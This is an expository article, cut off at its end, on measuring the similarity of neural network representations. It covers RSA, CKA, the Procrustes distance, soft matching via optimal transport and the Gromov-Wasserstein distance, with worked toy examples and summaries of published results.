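# Comparing neural network representations by optimal transport and structure matching, and what perturbed inputs do to the comparison

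## Representations, distances and transport plans

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. To find out whether two networks have learned the same thing, researchers often feed both the same inputs, record the activations at one layer of each, and compute a score for how similar the two recordings are. Neuroscientists use a similar method to test whether a brain region and a computer model organise images alike.

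*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty scores for comparing neural networks. One family of scores matches structure. Some pair up the individual neurons of two layers, while others test whether the inputs lie at the same distances from one another in both networks, or have the same close neighbours. Several use methods from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to receivers at the lowest cost. These scores are harder to interpret when somebody tampers with the inputs, because a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can still produce very different activations.

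Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity from functional similarity, which is agreement in what models output. Networks can give the same answers with quite different activations, so matching outputs are little evidence that the layers in between are similar. But if the outputs differ, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

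### Activations as a matrix

Here, a representation is the matrix of one layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs. For n inputs and a layer with d_X units (neurons or channels), the activation matrix X has n rows and d_X columns. Row i holds the layer's response to input i, and column j holds unit j's responses to all n inputs, which neuroscientists call the unit's tuning curve. The second network yields a matrix Y with n rows and d_Y columns. A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each input, which can be flattened into one long row to give a matrix of the same form.

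Each row of X corresponds to the same-numbered row of Y because both come from the same input. This known correspondence is the pairing. The columns have no such correspondence. Swapping units 3 and 7 of a layer, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer, swaps two columns of X but leaves every output unchanged. Because training begins from random weights, nothing makes a given feature end up in unit 3 of both networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) therefore treats unit indices as often arbitrary. The two layers may also differ in width, in which case Y cannot be subtracted from X.

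### Invariance

A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score as it was. For comparisons between networks, most measures are invariant to renumbering the units. How much further the invariance should go is a matter of dispute. It helps to picture the rows of X as a cloud of n points in a space with one axis per unit. Three changes to the cloud come up again and again:

- A rotation or reflection replaces X by XQ, where Q is a square matrix with QᵀQ = I (ᵀ marks the transpose). The cloud turns or flips rigidly, and every distance between inputs stays the same. Renumbering the units is a special case.
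- Scaling replaces X by αX for some positive number α. Every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor.
- A translation adds one fixed vector to every row. The cloud slides, and the distances stay the same.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for invariance to rotation and uniform scaling of matrices with centred columns, and against anything broader. There is a decent argument for the broader invariance to every invertible linear map X to XA. The next layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W, so replacing W with A⁻¹W cancels the effect of A and leaves the network's output unchanged.

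If a layer has at least as many units as the number of inputs, n, and its n activation vectors are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map carries them onto any other n linearly independent vectors in the same space. A score that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore give all such layers the same value, whatever they have learned. Layers this wide are common in convolutional networks.

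Kornblith and colleagues add that training is sensitive to linear maps, since gradient descent makes the fastest progress along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also plotted the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, along the two directions of largest variation in an intermediate layer, for two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The plots look alike. This is only one example on one dataset, but it suggests that the relative amount of variation along different directions carries information that a score should reflect.

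Khosla and Williams make the opposite objection. Many different sets of tuning curves produce the same point cloud up to rotation, so a rotation-invariant score cannot distinguish them by what single units respond to. Mathematics does not settle this argument, because the choice of invariance defines what counts as "the same". Even a perfect score shows only that two representations are the same up to the transformations that leave the measure unchanged.

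### Three inputs on a line

In a simple example of these definitions, two models each have a layer with a single unit and receive three inputs, a, b and c. Model X maps the inputs to 0, 1 and 3, and model Y maps them to 0, 2 and 3. The models differ only in b, which is nearer to a in model X and nearer to c in model Y.

The distance matrix of a representation is the table of distances between every pair of inputs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes its most basic form for brain recordings, a square, symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal and the inputs in the same order along rows and columns. A is the distance matrix of model X, and B is that of model Y.

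| | A: to a | A: to b | A: to c | B: to a | B: to b | B: to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from a | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| from b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| from c | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Because of the symmetry, only the pairs ab, ac and bc matter. Their distances are 1, 3, 2 in A and 2, 3, 1 in B.

### The standard scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, correlates the n(n − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of A with the corresponding distances in B. In the toy case both lists of distances have mean 2, so the deviations from the mean are (−1, 1, 0) for A and (0, 1, −1) for B. The products of the deviations sum to 1 and the squared deviations in each list sum to 2, so the correlation is 1/2.

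Nowhere in this calculation does anyone have to decide which unit of one model corresponds to which unit of the other. The review *Representational geometry* counts that as the attraction of the method, since working out such a correspondence can be difficult and generally takes a separate set of experimental data. With ordinary distances, RSA is invariant to rotation and translation because the distances are, and to scaling because a correlation does not change when one list doubles. The name covers a whole framework, though. Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured the dissimilarity of two inputs by correlating their activity patterns, and compared the tables by rank correlation. (In the toy case a rank correlation also gives 0.5, the distances being their own ranks.)

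Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, uses inner products in place of distances. One first subtracts from every column of X its mean. The table XXᵀ then holds the inner product of every pair of inputs, which is large and positive when two inputs lie far from the centre in the same direction. YYᵀ does the same for the other model. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the tables. In its linear form this comes to

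CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator has a second reading: it is also the sum of the squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is invariant to rotation, scaling and, thanks to the centring, translation.

In the toy case the centred positions are (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) for model X and (−5/3, 1/3, 4/3) for model Y, and CKA is (13/14)², about 0.86, well above the 0.5 from RSA. Inputs a and c lie far from the centre and contribute nearly all of the inner products, and the two models place them similarly. Input b is the only one on which the models differ much, but it contributes little because it lies close to the centre in both. For the same reason, a few outlying inputs can dominate CKA, a weakness that matters when someone perturbs the inputs.

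The Procrustes distance is the gap that remains between the two clouds after the best possible rotation or reflection:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

The squared Procrustes distance equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, so it can be computed without searching over rotations. Khosla and Williams point out that this formula also works for layers of unequal width. Centring the columns removes the effect of translation. The distance still depends on the overall size of the activations, as the appendix to *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes, so Khosla and Williams first rescale each matrix to size 1.

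On a line, Q can only leave the points alone or flip them. Leaving them alone is better in the toy case, and the distance after rescaling is √(2 − 2 · 13/14), about 0.38. A distance of 0 means the same shape, and the maximum is √2, about 1.41. The Procrustes distance has a formal advantage over RSA and CKA because it is a metric. It is symmetric, it is zero only when a permitted change turns one representation into the other, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to a third representation plus the distance from that representation to Y.

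### Suppliers and receivers

Optimal transport began in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move piles of earth into holes with the least effort. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) traces its development from Monge to Leonid Kantorovich, who in 1942 reformulated the problem so that a supplier could split its stock among several receivers. Modern methods build on his version.

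Two suppliers stand on a straight road, at kilometres 0 and 4, with 3 tonnes of grain each. Three receivers, at kilometres 1, 2 and 5, want 2 tonnes each. Let moving one tonne cost the square of the distance. A transport plan T is a table whose entry T_ij is the amount that supplier i sends to receiver j. No entry may be negative, every row must add up to what the supplier has, and every column must add up to what the receiver wants. This plan meets the conditions:

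| | Receiver at 1 | Receiver at 2 | Receiver at 5 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier at 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Supplier at 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Column total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

If C_ij is the cost per tonne from i to j, the total cost of the plan is the sum of C_ij · T_ij over the whole table, which here is 2 · 1 + 1 · 4 + 1 · 4 + 2 · 1 = 12. Other plans also have the right totals. For example, if each supplier sends one tonne to each receiver, the total cost is 44.

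No plan has a cost below 12. When the points lie on a line, a sweep from left to right finds an optimal plan, as Peyré (2025) proves for every convex cost in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. The leftmost supplier serves the leftmost receiver until the supplier runs out or the receiver's demand is met. The sweep then moves to the next supplier or receiver and repeats. This method fails when the points don't lie on a line, but the problem is still a linear program, which standard software can solve. Peyré also shows that there is always a sparse optimal plan. With 2 suppliers and 3 receivers, it has at most 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 nonzero entries, the number in the table above. When both sides have the same number of members and all weights are equal, some one-to-one matching is optimal.

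To turn the cost into a distance between distributions, we divide it by the total quantity, so that the weights on each side sum to 1, and take the square root. Here 12/6 = 2, so the Wasserstein distance is √2, about 1.41. This is the 2-Wasserstein distance, because the cost was squared distance. For a general power p ≥ 1, we take the p-th root. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) proves that the Wasserstein distance is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

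### Units, inputs and neighbourhoods

To compute a transport cost, we need a distance between the points in one set and the points in the other. The activation vectors of two networks lie in different spaces, so they don't come with one. If one layer has 512 units and the other 768, no distance is defined between the vectors they produce for the same photograph. Even when the layers have equal widths, their axes stand for different things. Several methods get round this problem, and they differ in what they match.

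The first approach is to match units. The columns of X and Y are points in the same space, with one axis per input, because both representations are computed from the same inputs. Ordinary transport therefore works, with the units of one layer as suppliers and those of the other as receivers. The result is the soft matching distance of Khosla and Williams.

One can instead match inputs and compare the distances between them within each network. RSA fixes the matching in advance. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is the lowest mismatch between the two networks' distance matrices over all transport plans between the inputs. Seyedi and colleagues stress that it requires only relative distances, not a shared space.

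A neighbourhood comparison keeps only the few closest inputs to each input and discards the rest of the distance matrix. In the toy case, the nearest neighbour of b is a in model X and c in model Y, while a and c each have b as their nearest neighbour in both models. Changes in the long distances do not affect the comparison as long as each input's closest inputs stay the same.

RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance all depend on the pairing of inputs. The soft matching distance does too, slightly less obviously, because two units' lists of responses are comparable only if both lists follow the same order of inputs. Gromov-Wasserstein does not need the pairing, which makes it useful when the pairing is unknown, for instance when two laboratories have shown their subjects different pictures.

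A comparison that ignores the pairing can miss differences between models, as the toy case shows. A and B contain the same three distances, and swapping the names a and c in model Y turns B into A exactly. A comparison that uses the pairing detects that the two models place b differently, while one that may rename the inputs detects no difference. That may well be acceptable for judging whether two models arrange their inputs in the same overall shape, but not for judging whether they treat the same photograph alike.

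### Adversarial inputs and robust models

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly, within a limit ε, to change a model's output. For an image, ε may cap the change to any single pixel. An input is adversarial for a particular model, and the same alteration may not change another model's output. A robust model is one trained on adversarial inputs so that alterations up to ε seldom change its output.

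Both definitions concern a network's input and output. Similarity scores depend on the activations in between, where the relevant quantity is η, the distance that an activation vector moves. A small ε does not guarantee a small η, and a model may give the same answer even when its activations shift considerably. Altering an input does not change how rows are paired, because an altered photograph of a dog keeps its row in both matrices. The numbers in that row change, and so do the n − 1 distances from that photograph to the other inputs.

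## Transport between units

Suppose first that two layers have the same number of units, d. One can renumber the units of one layer until its columns agree with the other layer's columns as closely as possible, and then measure the difference that remains. Khosla and Williams call the result the one-to-one matching distance:

d₁(X, Y) = min over P of ‖X − YP‖,

where P runs over the permutation matrices, which only reorder columns. This is the formula of the Procrustes distance with a smaller set of allowed changes. Every permutation is a rotation or reflection, so for the same two matrices the one-to-one distance is never smaller than the Procrustes distance.

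A layer with 512 units has 512! possible orderings, too many to try individually, but optimal transport can find the best one. For a given ordering, ‖X − YP‖² is the sum of the squared distances between each column x_i of X and the column y_j of Y matched to it, so the task is to pair two sets of d points to minimize this sum. If a unit may split its weight among several partners, the task becomes a linear program, and with equal widths at least one optimal solution is still a one-to-one matching. Good solvers find such a matching in time that grows roughly as d³ log d.

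### Layers of unequal width

Between a layer of 512 units and one of 768 there is no permutation, since at least 256 units would have no partner. Khosla and Williams keep the linear program and change only the totals. Each unit of X gets the weight 1/d_X and each unit of Y the weight 1/d_Y, so that both layers weigh 1 in all. A transport plan T then has rows that sum to 1/d_X and columns that sum to 1/d_Y, and the soft matching distance is

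d_soft(X, Y) = √( min over T of Σ T_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖² ),

with the sum over all pairs of units. The matching is "soft" because a unit may have several partners, each with a share of its weight.

The grain example from the previous section is a small case of soft matching. The two suppliers correspond to a layer of two units that respond to a single input with 0 and 4, and the three receivers to a layer of three units that respond with 1, 2 and 5. Each unit has weight 1/2 in the first layer and 1/3 in the second, and the soft matching distance is √2. With n inputs, the units are points in n-dimensional space instead of points along a road, but the distance is calculated the same way. When both layers have d units, the one-to-one distance is √d times the soft matching distance.

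The formula is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two sets of tuning curves, so it has the properties of a metric. It is symmetric because reversing a plan gives the same distance. The triangle inequality follows from combining the optimal plan from X to a third layer Z with the optimal plan from Z to Y. Sending the weight that arrives at each unit of Z on to Y in the proportions of the second plan gives a valid plan from X to Y. The distance under this combined plan is at most d_soft(X, Z) + d_soft(Z, Y), because the direct distance between two tuning curves is never longer than the distance through a third. The optimal plan from X to Y gives a distance no larger than the combined plan does, so d_soft(X, Y) ≤ d_soft(X, Z) + d_soft(Z, Y).

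A distance of 0 means the two layers contain the same tuning curves in the same proportions, so a layer that contains every unit of X twice is at distance 0 from X.

### The correlation score

Many people would rather read a similarity than a distance. If one centres every column and scales it to length 1, the inner product of x_i and y_j is the Pearson correlation between the two units. The soft matching correlation score is

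s(X, Y) = max over T of Σ T_ij x_iᵀy_j.

For columns of length 1, ‖x_i − y_j‖² = 2 − 2x_iᵀy_j, so d_soft² = 2 − 2s and the same plan solves both problems. When the widths are equal, s is the average correlation between matched units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) interprets s as the expected correlation between a pair of units drawn at random with probability T_ij, which also applies when the widths are unequal.

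In the toy case with three inputs on a line, each model has one unit, and the correlation between them is 13/14, or 0.93. Flipping the sign of model Y's unit lowers the soft matching score to −0.93 but does not change RSA, CKA or the Procrustes distance. Khosla and Williams describe the score as lying between zero and one. This isn't a strict bound, but it will usually hold for wide layers, where the plan can match units using the highest of many correlations.

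Khosla and Williams cite two earlier uses of transport between units, both from 2020. Singh and Jaggi's *Model fusion via optimal transport* aligns the neurons of separately trained networks in order to merge their weights. *Representation transfer by optimal transport*, by Li, Grandvalet and colleagues, transfers what one network has learned to another. Both methods are for building networks, whereas Khosla and Williams wanted to know how reproducible tuning curves are. Transport can also match things other than units. *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*, by Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), transports whole noisy trajectories of activity through time. It also minimises over rotations, so its distance does not capture what single units do.

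### The trouble with picking the best partner

A simpler score matches each unit of X to its most correlated unit in Y and averages those correlations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues used this kind of matching in *Convergent Learning* (2015), and Khosla and Williams call it semi-matching. Several units of X may be matched to the same unit of Y, and some units of Y may not be matched at all.

Khosla and Williams argue against it with three small networks. X and Y have three units each, and every unit of X is uncorrelated with every unit of Y. Here they scale the tuning curves to length 1 without centring them. Z has six units, the three from X and the three from Y.

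| Comparison | Best-partner score | Soft matching score |
|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0 | 0 |
| X with Z | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y with Z | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z with X | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By best-partner score, X is perfectly similar to Z and Z contains a perfect match for Y, yet X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5. Each unit of X has weight 1/3 and each unit of Z has weight 1/6, so the three units of Z that copy X can take only half of X's weight. The other half must go to the copies of Y, at correlation 0. The distance between X and Y is √2 ≈ 1.41 and each is at distance 1 from Z, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

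The underlying problem is that a unit is more likely to have a good partner in a layer with more units, so a very wide layer looks similar to every other layer. Forbidding two units of X to share a partner doesn't help. In this example it gives the same scores as best-partner matching, and it is undefined when matching the wider layer to the narrower one.

Testing whether one layer contains the units of another still requires a one-sided score, together with a null baseline that accounts for width. Z contains all of X, and the score from X to Z is correctly 1. A soft matching score of 0.5 would not show this, because two layers of the same width also score 0.5 if every matched pair correlates at 0.5.

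### A rotated layer

Rotating the plane spanned by two uncorrelated units, x₁ and x₂, by 45 degrees gives the new units (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The rotation preserves all distances between inputs, so the Procrustes distance is 0 and both RSA and CKA give 1. But each new unit has a correlation of only 1/√2 with its best match among the original units, so the soft matching score is 0.71.

Khosla and Williams applied such a rotation, chosen at random, to the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, and many of them visibly detect edges at particular angles. After the rotation, the filters show hardly any trace of edge detectors. Rotating first-layer filters is equivalent to rotating the activations before the nonlinearity, so the original and rotated versions count as the same representation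 under rotation-invariant measures.

Deeper filters are hard to interpret by eye, so Khosla and Williams tested those layers by rotating one network's activations. They drew a random rotation Q and applied a fraction α of it, from α = 0 (the original units) to α = 1 (the full rotation), computing the soft matching score with a second, unrotated network at each step. If the two networks share only their geometry and each has its own arbitrary axes, the original units should match no better than rotated ones. If training leads both to similar units, the score should fall as α increases from 0.

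Two copies of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs from different random starting weights, were significantly better aligned in their original units than in rotated ones, in both early and late layers. The same trend appeared between ResNet20 and a different architecture, VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related dataset CIFAR-100. The alignment score at full rotation is the null baseline. It need not be zero, because a transport plan that picks the best match among many units will find some correlation by chance. The difference between the scores in the original units and at full rotation supports the claim that the networks' units are more similar than expected by chance, though Khosla and Williams say that the units are obviously not identical.

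Their explanation also shows why the axes of single units are special to the computation, contrary to the argument that they are immaterial because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map. Most networks have a nonlinearity between the two layers. The common ReLU sets negative activations to zero, one unit at a time, so rotating before a ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it.

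### Voxels

The biological data were fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset of four people who each saw the same 1,000 photographs three times. The units are voxels, small blocks of tissue that each pool the activity of many neurons, so this tests tuning at a coarser grain than single cells. The study compared three high-level visual streams with the second-to-last layer of four image classifiers: two convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a hybrid of the two designs.

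Linear prediction, which fits a regression from all of a layer's units to each voxel, did not distinguish the models or the streams. But soft matching ranked the convolutional networks above the transformers for the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, and matched all the classifiers better to the ventral stream than to the other two. Khosla and Williams count this result in favour of soft matching because neuroscientists expected it. The argument would be weak on its own, since a measure biased towards the expected answer would produce the same result.

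A follow-up abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, reports consistent axes between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The breadth of such claims matters because, according to *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025), work on this question typically examines only a handful of models with one dataset and one measure.

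### The same features in different units

Two networks can have a low soft matching score even when they have learned exactly the same features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by letting each unit respond to a mixture of them. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, layer X gives each unit one feature, and layer Y mixes n features equally in each unit. The best match then has correlation 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If instead X groups the features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while Y groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the units in each matched pair share one of their two features, and with equal weights their correlation is 1/2.

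To see whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues built pairs of tiny networks that had to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they mixed their shared features so differently that almost no unit had a partner with a correlation of 0.5 or more. Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations through a larger number of seldom-active units, ideally one per feature. For the pairs with 16 and 32 units, soft matching gave much higher scores between these sparse codes than between the original units. For the pair with 8 units, the sparse codes scored lower than the original units, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common.

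Results on full-size image classifiers were similar but less consistent. In pairs of vision transformers, the sparse codes matched better than the original units at both depths tested. In pairs of ResNet50 networks, they matched better in a deep layer but worse in an intermediate one. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, and Longon and colleagues concede that a sparse autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering existing ones. The algebra holds even if it does. Soft matching tests both whether two layers have the same features and whether they distribute them over units in the same way, so a low score could come from a difference in either.

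### Matching layers as well as units

To compare whole networks, the usual procedure matches each layer of the first network to the most similar layer of the second. This is best-partner matching applied to layers instead of units, and it has the same defects. It can match several layers to the same partner, and the result depends on which network goes first.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) applies the same repair to the matching of layers. For every pair of layers, the method first finds the minimum-cost transport plan between their units, where the cost of matching two units is one minus their correlation. The minimum costs form a table with a row for each of the first network's L layers and a column for each of the second network's M layers. A second transport problem uses this table as its costs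 and gives each layer weight 1/L in the first network and 1/M in the second. Its solution specifies how much of each layer in one network to match with each layer in the other. If L = M, some one-to-one matching of layers is optimal. If one network is deeper, a layer of the shallower one can spread its weight over several layers of the other.

Each unit's activations are predicted from the units matched to it, mixed across layers according to the second plan. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations on inputs held out from the fitting. One comparison used 2,552 text prompts and open language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Its control kept the unit plans but shuffled which layers were matched.

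| Language models | Multi-level transport | Shuffled layers | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

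Multi-level transport has the highest score in every row. But shuffled layers beat the best single layer in four of the six pairs, and they score only 0.009 to 0.048 lower than the full method. Much of the advantage over the usual procedure therefore seems to come from averaging over several layers, whichever they are. The transport plans are better evidence than the scores that the layers correspond. They are close to diagonal, with early layers matched to early ones and late layers to late ones, although the method does not impose an order.

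With brains, the correct correspondence between regions is known in advance. Shah and Khosla treated visual regions as layers and voxels as units, and compared four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. The multi-level plans matched each region to the same region in the other person, which independent matching failed to do. This did not improve prediction. The scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.244, equal to those from independent matching or up to 0.003 lower. Here the shuffled control did much worse, at 0.109 to 0.135, so in the brain it matters which regions are matched. The absolute scores are low. They partly reflect how closely individual voxels correspond between people, but noise in fMRI recordings also lowers them.

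Multi-level transport performed worst on vision transformers. In ten pairs of models from the DINOv2 and ViT-MAE families, it beat independent matching in five and lost in five, in one case scoring 0.149 against 0.417. Shah and Khosla then allowed a rotation for each pair of layers before matching the units. The scores rose to between 0.580 and 0.850, ahead of independent matching with rotations in all ten pairs. They had reason to expect this, because a transformer's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) appears to have no special axes, so there is little reason for its single units to agree between models. With the rotation included, the method no longer tests whether single units agree. Whether they carry shared structure seems to depend on the architecture and the location within it, so the positive findings from small convolutional networks should not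 be extended to transformers.

This comparison takes considerable computation because every pair of layers needs its own unit-level plan. The rotations required too much computation for the language models and the brain data.

### Soft matching among other measures

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a study first released in September 2025, asked which measures recover differences that are known beforehand. They took 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. A good measure, on their criterion, gives higher scores within families than between them. They quantified this by

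d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √((σ²_within + σ²_between)/2),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the similarity scores. Soft matching reached a d′ of 3.59, the Procrustes alignment 2.96 and linear prediction 2.09. Two measures based on canonical correlation, which are blind to a still wider range of linear maps, came last with 1.55 and 1.02. Among the methods that fit a mapping from one layer to another, then, separation got worse as the mapping became more flexible. The fMRI data showed a similar pattern when Wu and colleagues asked the measures to tell visual regions apart across people.

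RSA scored 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, both slightly above soft matching, although neither matches units. The geometry of the inputs in representation space is evidently enough to tell these families apart, so soft matching's score does not show that single units hold the distinguishing information. The criterion is also limited because it rewards measures for being sensitive to architecture and training method. If two models from different families had learned the same representation, a measure that correctly rated them as identical would score lower for it.

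## Transport between distance matrices

The soft matching distance works because the units of two layers lie in one space, with an axis for each input. The inputs have no such common space, so the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance uses only the distances between inputs within each network. It measures the mismatch between the two distance matrices under the best matching of inputs.

*Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (Mémoli, Vose and Williamson, 2024) traces the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to Mémoli's work from 2007 and 2011 and, further back, to the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which Edwards constructed in 1975 to compare spaces whose points carry no weights.

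### The formula

Let A be the distance matrix of n inputs in the first network and B that of m inputs in the second. Each input has weight 1/n on the first side and 1/m on the second, so the rows of a transport plan T sum to 1/n and its columns to 1/m. Then

GW(A, B) = min over T of Σ (A_ik − B_jl)² T_ij T_kl,

where i and k run over the inputs of the first network, and j and l over those of the second. Each term involves two matches. The plan matches an amount T_ij of input i to input j, and an amount T_kl of input k to input l. If both matches are good, the distance from i to k in the first network should equal the distance from j to l in the second. The squared difference measures how far this fails, and the product T_ij T_kl gives the failure more weight the more strongly the plan relies on both matches.

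When the plan T matches n inputs one-to-one with n inputs, each of its nonzero entries is 1/n. The sum is then the mean squared difference between the distances in A and the matched distances in B, over all n² ordered pairs of inputs.

In ordinary transport T appears once in each term, because the cost of sending i to j doesn't depend on the rest of the plan. Here it appears twice, and whether j is a good match for i depends on where the plan sends all the other inputs. (Some papers take the square root of the sum. The root satisfies the triangle inequality. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are sums without the root.)

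In the toy case with three inputs, model X maps a, b and c to 0, 1 and 3, and model Y maps them to 0, 2 and 3. Under the true pairing, the distances ab and bc each differ by 1 between the models, and ac is the same in both. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the squared differences add up to 4, and multiplying by (1/3)² gives 4/9. If a in model X is instead matched to c in model Y, c to a, and b to itself, all three distances agree and the mismatch is 0.

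| Plan | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| True pairing | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| a and c swapped | 0 |
| Half of each | 20/9 ≈ 2.22 |
| Even plan (every entry 1/9) | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |

So the GW distance between these models is 0, even though they disagree about which inputs are similar. If a, b and c are photographs of a cat, a dog and a lorry, model X places the dog near the cat and model Y places it near the lorry. This is about as large a disagreement as three photographs on a line allow.

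GW is a minimum over transport plans, one of which is the true pairing, so it never exceeds that pairing's mismatch and may be far lower. A low value shows that some plan makes the two sets of distances agree, but not that the same inputs play the same roles in both networks. A high value is more informative because it means every plan, including the true pairing, leaves a large mismatch.

### Invariances

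Rotating, reflecting or translating the activations of either network does not change GW or RSA with ordinary distances. Reordering the inputs of only one network also leaves GW unchanged, but can change RSA.

A_ik − B_jl is a difference between two numbers, so the layers can have different widths and don't need a common space. The formula does not pair input i of the first network with input i of the second, so the networks can receive different inputs, and different numbers of them. If all inputs have equal weight and no two inputs to the same network have the same representation, GW is 0 exactly when reordering the inputs of one network turns its distance matrix into the other's.

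Doubling all of one network's activations doubles its distances and generally changes GW, so researchers usually rescale the matrices first. Some divide by the mean distance and others equalise the medians, and values from studies that rescale differently are not comparable.

### Searching for the plan

When the numbers of inputs are equal, finding the best one-to-one matching is a quadratic assignment problem, in which the objective depends on pairs of choices. Seyedi and colleagues cite proofs that this problem and computing GW between finite spaces are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

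The toy case shows why the best plan is hard to find. The true pairing has mismatch 4/9 and the swapped plan has 0, but a plan halfway between them has 20/9, so the mismatch rises before it falls along the straight line from one to the other. This could not happen in a convex problem, where repeatedly making small changes that reduce the mismatch would always lead to the best plan. With Euclidean distances, the GW mismatch is concave, meaning that along every line between two plans it is straight or curves downwards. Some optimal plan is therefore at a corner of the set of plans, and with n equally weighted inputs on each side, that plan is a one-to-one matching.

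Most studies of neural networks use a conditional-gradient solver. It starts from some permitted plan and computes, for every i and j, how the mismatch would change if a little more weight went from i to j. It then uses these numbers as the costs in an ordinary linear transport problem, moves the current plan part or all of the way towards the solution, and repeats. The method converges to a stationary point, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*. At that point the linear problem offers no further improvement, but another plan may still have a smaller mismatch.

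The result of the search depends on the starting plan. If the solver starts from the true pairing in the toy case, the linear problem returns the same pairing, and the search stops at once with a mismatch of 4/9. If it starts from the even plan, which is always permitted, the linear problem amounts to sorting the inputs by their total distance to the others. These totals are 4, 3 and 5 for a, b and c in model X, and 5, 3 and 4 in model Y. Matching equal totals gives the swapped plan, so the solver reaches a mismatch of 0 in a single step.

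A solver's answer is thus an upper limit on GW, so a low value proves that GW is low, but a high value may come from a poor search. Researchers usually guard against this by running the solver from many starting plans and keeping the lowest result. Seyedi and colleagues tested this strategy on assignment problems and consistently found near-optimal solutions.

Entropic solvers add a penalty of strength λ that favours spread-out plans. The penalty smooths the problem and allows fast computation by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. But it also makes every entry of the plan positive, so each input sends some weight to every input on the other side, and even two identical representations have a mismatch above 0. As λ grows, the plan approaches the even plan, whose mismatch in the toy case is 8/3. An entropic value should therefore be reported with its λ and compared with the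 value for two identical representations instead of with 0.

The sum has n⁴ terms, or more than four billion for 256 inputs. For squared differences, most of this computation is unnecessary. Expanding the square leaves a constant minus 2 Σ A_ik B_jl T_ij T_kl, which matrix multiplication evaluates in roughly n³ steps. This is practical for hundreds or a few thousand inputs, and most studies take a random sample of about that size.

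### Equidistant classes

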